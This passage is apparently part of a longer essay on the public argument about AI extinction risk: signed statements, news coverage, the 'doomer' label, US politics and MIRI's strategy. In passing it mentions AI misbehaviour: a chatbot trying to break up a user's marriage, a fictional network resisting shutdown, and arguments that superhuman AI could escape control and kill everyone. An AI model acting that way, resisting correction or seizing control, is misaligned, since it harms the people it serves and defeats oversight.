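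The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signatories had no workable way to carry out the ban. He argued that it would need a global body with enormous power, and that nobody would enjoy signing a text that said so. Max Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed both short statements, recounts the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

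Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply been against ever building superintelligence. He objected to the condition "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the authors added the condition to win over people like Ball.

Tegmark's comparison is a fair defence of stating a goal before the details, but it does not solve Ball's problem. Whoever drafts a bill to ban superintelligence has to decide which systems it covers and who checks compliance. Mowshowitz reads the statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and expects this to affect little AI work for years if the sceptics are right that superintelligence is far off. Another signatory could read it as forbidding much earlier steps.

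### Agreement on substance or on wording

The demands in a text seem to have mattered more than its length to the company heads who signed the extinction statement in 2023. That statement proposed no remedy. The pause letter is headed by a one-sentence version of its demand, which is only 23 words long but would have committed them to stopping work. The 2025 statement is also short, and they were not among its prominent supporters. The three texts came out at different times and from two organisations, so other differences may also have affected who signed.

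The 2023 signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, even if their reasons for worrying differed. Before the statement, a researcher who talked about extinction risked looking like a crank, but afterwards she could point to the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies. Making it common knowledge that experts were worried was most of what the Center for AI Safety had hoped for.

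Beyond that, the signatories agreed on little. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, under which companies could keep building. Krueger has since told the Canadian committee that governments need to slow or pause AI development immediately, and suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Both men would call their plan "mitigating the risk". Schneier did not accept that the risk existed. Nobody has surveyed the signatories to find out how many read the sentence as he did.

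Mowshowitz suggested in 2025 asking the original signatories to reaffirm the 2023 statement, because he thought many people had become worse on AI risk since then. A refusal would be informative, but Altman and Krueger could both say yes, so asking each of them what evidence would make them stop building would be more useful.

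## News coverage of AI catastrophe before and after 2023

Most people who knew of the pause letter or the extinction statement probably learned of them from the news, where alarming stories about AI had been popular for months. In February 2023, *The New York Times* ran Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had declared its love for him and tried to break up his marriage. The front-page headline was "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out". Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, according to *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Freethink essay by a critic of the coverage. The story showed a very large audience a machine that seemed to want something, though nothing close to a takeover had happened.

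### The spring of 2023

At the end of March, *TIME* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not signed the pause letter because he thought its demands were too modest. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that one that doesn't care could use their atoms for something else. People who fought it would be like a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

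The headline of Yudkowsky's article was "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down." It called for a shutdown without mentioning the danger, whereas the extinction statement two months later warned of extinction and proposed no measures. Critics also remembered the article's discussion of air strikes. Freethink's essay mentions the strikes alongside talk of burning down laboratories, but omits that Yudkowsky meant them as a way for states to enforce an international ban.

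On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI. He told the paper that fake pictures and text would soon leave people unable to tell what was true, that AI might take many jobs, and that future systems could be dangerous because they learn unexpected behaviour. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Anyone who read only the headline, in which "the Godfather of A.I." warned of "danger ahead", learned that an important man was worried but not what worried him. A resignation also suits the news better than an argument does, because it happens on a particular day and requires someone to give something up. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had the same advantage.

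In June, soon after the extinction statement, *TIME* put the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted in "HUMANITY." The cover presented AI as the cause but did not explain how AI might end humanity or how likely that was.

Writers could see that stories about AI catastrophe drew readers. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* tweeted in mid-2023 that five times as many people had read his article on AI's worst cases as his article on its best cases, though he later deleted the tweet. The more popular article's headline quoted Yudkowsky: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." Ian Hogarth said that his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it came out. Freethink collected these examples, which probably overstate the pattern because writers are more likely to mention their readership when an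 article does well.

### The Terminator

Freethink's essay also quotes a headline from the same period, "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" Everything in it except "could go extinct" and "superhuman AI" comes from the film. In the usual argument for AI catastrophe, the machine doesn't need a body and has no grudge against people.

Picture editors had made the same association for years, as *The Independent* did with its still from *I, Robot* in 2015. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, who was then director of the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, mentions articles illustrated with the T-600, a robot from the Terminator films. He also reports that many computer scientists in industry complain privately about coverage obsessed with "killer robots".

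Campaigners use "killer robots" for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, while other people use it for machines that turn on humanity. The two meanings make news pictures more confusing, because a photograph of an armed robot suits an article about weapons but misleads in one about a language model. Anthis and colleagues used a computer to group words that occur in similar contexts, and found traces of this mixture. One newspaper topic, which they labelled as campaigns about existential risk, contained both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". On Twitter, "Terminator" appeared with "RoboCop" in a topic about films, while the existential risk topic included "take over", "wipe out" and "singularity".

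The Terminator films contain something close to the real argument. A military computer network starts a nuclear war after its operators panic and try to switch it off, which resembles the step in the argument where a system resists correction. A still of a metal skeleton with red eyes doesn't convey that plot.

People who dislike the imagery disagree about the harm it does. Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, told Freethink's author that films have conditioned everybody to expect an AI takeover, which would make the public too easy to frighten. Others think the imagery makes the danger look silly. Sergio, the name Anthis and colleagues give a software engineer they interviewed in 2023, said he can't take a speaker seriously when he hears "catastrophic" or other "big sounding words": "I switch off completely." Both reactions are plausible, and a newspaper shows the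 same picture to both kinds of reader. Anthis and colleagues suspect that the science-fiction image of AI as a humanlike machine is one of the hardest to change, because decades of films have reinforced it.

### What researchers counted

Researchers who counted articles found far fewer doomsday scenarios than one Freethink writer's account suggests. The writer recalls that the media was "flooded with doomsday scenarios" around the time of *TIME*'s June 2023 cover.

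Newspapers were already covering fears of losing control of AI before the boom. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had commissioned the 2009 panel at Asilomar, analysed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, tracking keywords and whether the tone was positive or negative. According to Anthis and colleagues, they found growing concern about loss of control, along with hope for benefits such as better health care.

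Shortly before ChatGPT's release, however, leading American newspapers hardly mentioned catastrophe. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed the benefits and costs of AI mentioned in 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, and all discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and usually only because someone was criticising them as hype.

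In interviews that Chubb, Reed and Cowling held in 2020, academics complained that fantasies of superintelligence crowded out stories about ordinary AI. Vicsek and colleagues point out that a year later, nearly all the AI stories in these three newspapers were about ordinary AI. The academics may have had films, books or other newspapers in mind, but their complaint does not fit the elite American press of 2021.

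The broadest count, in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers the AI boom. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had the full text of 42,853 articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported negative effects of AI, summarise those effects and sort them into categories. One article could count under several categories.

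| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles. If articles that discussed no negative effects never mentioned it, those 1,180 made up less than 3 percent of the AI coverage in the sample. Among articles on negative effects, the share that mentioned existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa.

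The figure is rough. Across all categories, GPT-4o's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well, scoring 0.60 out of a maximum of 1, though it caught at least 70 percent of the existential risks they had identified. The existential risk category is broader than extinction and includes a loss of control that leads to war. Allaham and colleagues could not read about three quarters of the articles they had found because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably underrepresented. The figure also covers 34 months, so it averages the spring of 2023 with much quieter periods.

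People may remember reading many stories about extinction even though the average share was only 7 percent. The count gives a front-page article the same weight as one that hardly anybody opened. If the stories about extinction drew several times as many readers as the others, they made up a much larger share of what people read than of what newspapers published. Freethink quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind the 27-country count, as lamenting the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". If he is right, a fairly small number of articles, along with the films, could have been enough to shape that understanding.

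Headlines are another reason why impressions differ from counts, since studies of headlines tend to find gloomier coverage than studies of full articles. Freethink cites a British analysis from early 2023 in which just 13 percent of headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. By contrast, Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of AI coverage, most of them from before the boom, which found largely positive evaluations. Vicsek and colleagues note that coverage grew so much after ChatGPT that most researchers have looked only at headlines or parts of articles.

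Anthis and colleagues had the largest collection, with 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They mostly looked at the sentences around terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "robot", and used the resulting topics to guide their 57 interviews. This method is good at finding which ideas occur together, but it was not designed to measure what share of coverage concerned extinction. The newspapers gave relatively more attention to components of AI systems, such as smart speakers and chips, while the tweets gave more to social and political issues.

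All these samples end by October 2024, before the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and the coverage of September 2026, so the 7 percent figure may not describe the news today.

Researchers also can't tell from article counts whether coverage frightens people or frightened people seek it out. To find out, they have to track both coverage and fear over time. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) did this in the Netherlands for *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, combining repeated surveys with a computer analysis of news about ChatGPT. A moral panic is a wave of public fear out of proportion to the threat. Dubèl and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on the part news outlets play in such panics, though people often blame the media for them.

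### Left and right

Across the 27 countries, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI's negative effects, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets. A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared coverage in six countries over the same period. It also sorted 7,893 American articles by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check.

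| Type of risk | Right-wing US outlets | Left-wing US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 36.1% | 24.9% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 25.7% | 36.7% |
| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Right-wing outlets covered discrimination by AI more than left-wing ones did, which is less surprising given the examples they chose. They complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a facial recognition error.

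The study does not list extinction separately but includes it in a wider category for unsafe and failing AI systems. Within that category, right-wing outlets tended to report that AI might annihilate humankind or escape human control, while left-wing outlets tended to report that ChatGPT had "crude guardrails" that were easy to break. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with examples rather than counts, and right-wing outlets published only about 6 percent of the American sample, or some 460 articles.

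They also noticed that coverage of this category lacked the politicised language found in articles about bias and misuse. Extinction therefore seems to have been a less partisan subject than bias or misuse until late 2024, which may have made it easier for Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to sign the same statement in 2025.

### Whether doomsday belongs in the news

In the summer of 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A week later, *The Washington Post* ran an article on how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated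 on the AI apocalypse". It quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, answered the editorial in a Royal Society journal. The title of his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), is the slogan he hoped people would adopt for the principle that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks the limit for a danger to everybody alive should be at least as strict as the limit for commercial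 flights, which he puts very roughly at one serious accident in 10 million.

Even a small chance that a danger is real is reason enough to keep watching it, so anyone who wants to drop the subject has to be almost certain that it isn't. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors could be that certain when leading researchers disagreed with them.

An obvious objection is that this would let anybody demand attention by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by making an enormous but absurd promise. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. A sceptic could object that such numbers are guesses. Price accepts that they are imprecise, but says the same of many estimates in risk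 management, including those for *Challenger*.

His argument is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but editors can't use it to decide how much space to give it. A risk can be serious enough to justify a permanent team of researchers and still not belong on a magazine cover. Price wants people to study near and distant dangers together, and readers can accept *Nature*'s case for attention to present harms without ridiculing the distant ones. The counts also weaken the editors' premise, since newspapers in the 27-country sample wrote about societal harms seven times as often as existential ones. Attention is harder to measure than the number of articles, but researchers have since tested whether doom headlines make people care less about immediate harms.

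*Nature*'s editors wanted less talk of doomsday so that governments would deal with present harms. Other critics of alarming coverage drew the opposite political conclusion. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady and Castro (2023) also complained in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that exaggerated fears had crowded out reasonable discussion. They wanted less alarm in general and recommended that policymakers "hit pause" on new rules for generative AI until the hysteria had passed.

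Much of the dispute is about which sources reporters rely on. Nielsen describes a 2018 British study in which nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Vicsek and colleagues measured how this affects tone. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly presented benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake.

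Journalists can resist this by adding criticism of their own. Because reporters at *The New York Times* did so, 38 percent of its articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the articles that quoted former employees of technology companies, 56 percent were mainly about costs, although there were only 32 such articles.

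In 2021 and 2022, relying on company sources made coverage more cheerful. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, so a reporter who quoted only industry executives could still end up with a story about human extinction. *Nature*'s editors suspected that this suited the industry. Anthis and colleagues suggest a plausible way that warnings could help the industry without anybody planning it, though they did not measure how often this happens. Someone warns that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it strictly. As people repeat the warning, they drop the call for regulation, and investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

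A Freethink essay complains instead that reporters quote warnings without explaining who pays for them. It names three donors behind hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. It adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Readers should know this, just as they should know when a source sells AI. But money can't explain every warning, since Hinton gave up a job at Google before he issued his.

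The essay also accuses the people behind the warnings of changing their vocabulary as politicians came to see AI as an opportunity. It says they now talk about "national security" and "catastrophic dual-use" systems (AI with both peaceful and destructive uses) instead of "human extinction". The change isn't necessarily deceptive, since the Bletchley declaration, which 28 countries endorsed, doesn't mention extinction either. Not everyone changed their wording. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

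## The label "doomer" and its opposites

People who warn about AI have little say over what others call them. The most common name is "doomer", which predates the public argument about AI. In the 2000s, people who expected the world to run short of oil met on internet forums. Those who thought industrial society would then collapse were called doomers, and some happily used the word for themselves while trading survival advice.

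The word spread further as a joke. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a set of cartoon men with names that rhymed with "boomer", including the Doomer, a chain-smoking twenty-something who had given up on life. A year later, young people began to dismiss their elders with "OK boomer", which was easily adapted to "OK doomer". People also argue about "climate doomers", who, according to the 2026 blog post *On AI Doom*, believe that warming will inevitably drive humanity extinct.

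Climate campaigners dislike doomers who think extinction is inevitable, because people who believe that have no reason to cut emissions. In the AI debate, people mostly use "doomer" for those who want to do more about the danger.

### Plausible, probable or certain

An "AI doomer" may think a catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, or that it is probable, or, much less often, that it is certain.

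Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, is a doomer only in the weakest sense. So is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in 2025 that the chance was at least 95 percent if development continued on its current path. Even he is not a doomer in the third sense, since he wrote the book to get people to stop.

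In a 2025 NPR report, Martin Kaste uses the word "doomer" for Soares and for James Miller, an economist at Smith College, but not for Jonathan Liu, the person in the report who comes closest to fatalism. Liu, a software developer, hoped superintelligence would bring a utopia in which nobody has to work. He also put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, and said he was smiling about it "because there's nothing we can do about it". That is close to the attitude of a climate doomer. Miller has put off a risky brain operation because he expects superhuman AI either to end civilisation within a few years or, if he is very lucky, to offer him a safer treatment.

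People seem to apply the label "doomer" based more on what someone does about the risk than on the probability he gives. Dario Amodei's estimate in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) was 10 to 25 percent, at least as high as Hinton's, but he had also raised $7.3 billion to build AI.

The label can also lead writers to distort a person's estimate of the risk. In March 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that the government's new AI Safety Institute was about to hire a "leading AI doomer" who predicted a 50/50 chance of AI wiping out humanity. This was Paul Christiano, whose own list of probabilities put the death of most humans at only 20 percent.

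Some definitions of "doomer" don't require belief in a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That would include a trade unionist who worries about wages but has never thought about extinction.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, proposed more exact names in 2024. He called people "risk fractionalists" if they put the risk below about 2 percent, "AGI-wary" from 2 to 20 percent, "AGI-alarmed" from 20 to 80 percent, and "AGI-grim" above that. These terms would separate Hinton from Soares, but they didn't catch on, perhaps because a term like "AGI-wary" doesn't work as an insult.

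A broad label also makes it easier to blame one person's acts on everyone else it covers. In 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the driveway gate of Sam Altman's home. According to *On AI Doom*, he was carrying documents about near-certain extinction. If he and Hinton are both called "doomers", a critic can hold the attack against Hinton, who has never suggested anything of the kind.

### Accelerationists, decels and effective altruists

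In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its best-known advocate was "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* identified the following year as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and trust markets and competition to deal with the problems. They chose the name themselves, and many added "e/acc" to their profiles.

The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of the movement's largest donors pay for research on AI risk. Accelerationists called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. In one way the insult is more accurate than "doomer", because it concerns policy. Somebody who wants a pause is a decel whether she puts the risk at 5 percent or at 95. But the word is a poor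 fit for people who only want companies to test their systems before release.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience in 2023. In June he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which described belief in AI risk as a cult and divided the people who warn about it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited from it. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". In Entman's terms, Andreessen still warned of mass death but held the people who would slow AI responsible for it.

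Andreessen also listed "existential risk" beside "tech ethics" and "sustainability" as names for one long campaign against technology. His list grouped people who fear extinction with people who think talk of extinction distracts from bias and fraud, although the two sides had argued with each other for much of that year.

Some critics of both sides group them together. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who cite the acronym in a review of research on AI's existential risks, trace Andreessen, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord to the same "Longtermist movement". The three may share some intellectual influences, but Ord thinks unaligned AI is the greatest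 threat to humanity's future, and Andreessen thinks that belief is part of the problem.

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc" as a position between the camps. The d can stand for "defensive". He wants faster progress in technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and more caution about those that favour an attacker. His p(doom) is about 12 percent, so people could call him either a doomer or an accelerationist.

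"Effective altruist" has also become an insult, especially since Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, was convicted of fraud. In 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* used both "effective altruism" and "Doomsayer" to warn readers about Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation research institute. Even "safety" became somewhat less respectable that year, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

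Soares dislikes the term "AI safety" for the opposite reason, that it sounds too mild. "Safety is for seat belts," he told Kaste. He said nobody in a car heading for a cliff would discuss car safety, because they would need to stop the car.

### Replies from people called doomers

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejects the label "doomer". When a journalist accused him of "doomer posting", he answered, "I think the word 'doomer' is kind of insane", according to Gizmodo, which itself called him an "AI doomlord". He said anyone could see why by looking at what the companies' chief executives say in public. His point is that a word for a fringe doesn't fit a view that the heads of the industry have signed their names to.

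This works only against critics who respect those executives. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used for AI, doesn't defer to his fellow chief executives. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called it "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, and urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" company heads. He thought it more dangerous to scare workers and companies away from using AI.

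Others accept the word. Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, calls himself a "doomer". The 2023 blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* treats doomerism as a matter of degree, which softens the label. But one LessWrong moderator wanted users to drop the word, arguing that it turns a belief into an identity, which people defend much harder than they defend an estimate.

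### David Sacks and the White House

David Sacks did more than any other official to bring "doomer" into government. A venture capitalist, he was Donald Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* (June 2025) reported him dismissing a prediction of 20 percent unemployment. Fortune's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) covered an August post in which he argued that doomers had expected one AI model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models were performing at similar levels. That is evidence against Bostrom's fast takeoff by a single project, though it has less bearing on scenarios with many competing systems.

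Sacks then turned to motives, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported the accusation and noted that he and other members of the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles themselves. A month later he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) summarised this as an alleged billion-dollar plot by effective altruist billionaires. The donors exist, and Freethink's essay names several of the same people, but people can have plenty of reasons to distrust AI without hearing from these donors.

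Trump administration officials found "doomer" harder to use as a label once a model alarmed them too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, in the spring of 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, from roughly 50 companies to about 120. The White House gave security as a reason, while officials were trying to get the model into more government agencies.

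After Coxon's resignation, Trump went further than Sacks had. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes posts on 14 September in which Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That day he also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference and put him on speaker. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience, according to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*, though he conceded that "we have to be careful".

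A week later he wrote that the people who now say AI will kill us are the same ones who predicted death from global warming. Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) presented this as an attack on "AI doomers", but Trump's word was "hoax", which implies that the people spreading the warning are lying or have fallen for a lie, while a doomer can be sincere and merely too gloomy.

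Sacks called the warnings a "panic" and noted that it was election season. But he also told Amodei, in effect, "If you can't control it, then don't do it," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Seth Lazar and his colleagues had told the company heads nearly the same thing in 2023. Sacks wanted Anthropic to postpone going public until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop".

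CNN headlined one of its stories that month "AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer' says one Trump official". Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity*, an apparently automated rewrite under the same headline, misses the joke and describes the official as taking up the doomers' cause.

### Cruz beside Sanders

Concern about AI crosses party lines, so "doomer" isn't simply a Republican name for Democrats. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post, in the same week that Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory government testing of advanced AI, and that October Steve Bannon had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Members of both parties also support the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would set up oversight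 of advanced models. CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax* quotes Democrat Ted Lieu, who supports the Kill Switch Act, as saying that people must be able to turn off every AI model.

Cruz and Sanders agree more about the danger than about the remedy. In 2025 Cruz led an attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, while Sanders wants to halt development until there are rules.

The administration was divided too. *It's going to be fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an anonymous industry source as saying that "most of the administration is accelerationist". The same source named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the most worried. One source is weak evidence for the views of a whole government, but the quote does suggest that "accelerationist", once a name that a group of Twitter users gave themselves, had become an ordinary description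 of officials.

### What voters think

*On AI Doom* predicted in 2026 that once extinction became a major political issue, the argument would "collapse into identity politics", with advocates of safety on the left and opponents of regulation on the right. Bareis and colleagues, in a review of 81 academic papers, already call the public controversy "divided and polarized". Their judgement describes the people who argue about AI in public, but voters may be less divided.

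| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| University of Maryland, reported 2026 | Want a government agency to regulate and monitor AI | 85% | 79% |

The parties differ most on trust, but the question about trust brings to mind whoever is in power. They hardly differ on concern, and large majorities of both want regulation. None of these questions mentions extinction, so a Republican who is worried about AI in daily life may be thinking of something like her children's homework.

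A POLITICO poll published on 16 September 2026 found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that more people favoured pausing the development of advanced models than opposed it. A majority that large can't come from one party alone, but the overall figure doesn't show how far apart the parties are. POLITICO published the poll two days after Trump's barrage of posts, so it probably reflects little of their effect. ITPro also mentions a University of Massachusetts poll in which 23 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 57 percent disapproved.

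Many voters may not yet know their party's position. Once they do, they tend to follow it. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported that liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy when told that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one when told that Republicans did. Similarly, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) found that Republicans moved towards a policy, whether liberal or conservative, when they heard that Trump favoured it. On this evidence, "hoax" could move Republican opinion on AI a good deal, unless Cruz, Hawley and Bannon keep telling the same voters to worry.

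Those experiments varied who supported a policy. Experiments that changed only a name have had mixed results. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2011) asked Americans whether they thought "global warming" or "climate change" was happening. Among Republicans, 44 percent said "global warming" was happening and 60 percent said "climate change" was, while Democrats answered about the same for both terms. But the psychologist Michael Wood (2016) found that readers believed claims labelled "conspiracy theories" no less than the same claims described with a neutral word.

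None of these experiments was about AI or tested the word "doomer". Wood's is probably the closest parallel, because "conspiracy theory" is also a term of ridicule. His result suggests that an insult can show listeners which side a speaker is on without changing what they believe about his claim. Sacks had been attacking doomers for over a year by the time POLITICO published its poll, and most respondents still saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

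The insult may still affect what people are willing to say. According to David Krueger, fear for their jobs similarly kept AI researchers quiet about extinction. An experimenter could test whether the "doomer" label does this by attributing the same warning to "a researcher" for half the participants and to "an AI doomer" for the rest. She would need to ask them both how worried they are and whether they would admit it to a friend.

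## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book whose title is a slogan

Few people fit the stricter senses of "doomer" as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. Soares spent about ten years trying to work out how to align a superhuman AI, which he told Kaste had "been going poorly". Their book is about 60,000 words long, according to Soares's announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), and takes some four hours to read. Its title states its conclusion, which someone passing the book in a shop can read in under five seconds.

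### MIRI turns to the public

Early in 2024 MIRI announced that communication and policy would come before alignment research. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI expected ordinary politics to weaken any strong law through compromise, so it wanted legislators to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

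Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on sounding weird. MIRI decided against this because many organisations already took the diplomatic route, and it believed that many of their staff agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought audiences could tell when somebody was manipulating them. Its most important reason was that only the full message would get people to accept a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. This assumes a shutdown is necessary. Somebody who thinks testing and monitoring would be enough doesn't need such a frightening message, and may worry that it will put off the people who would do the testing.

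Most people who know only the book's title would be surprised by MIRI's view, given in a footnote to the strategy, that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. MIRI wants people to build it once they know how to do so safely.

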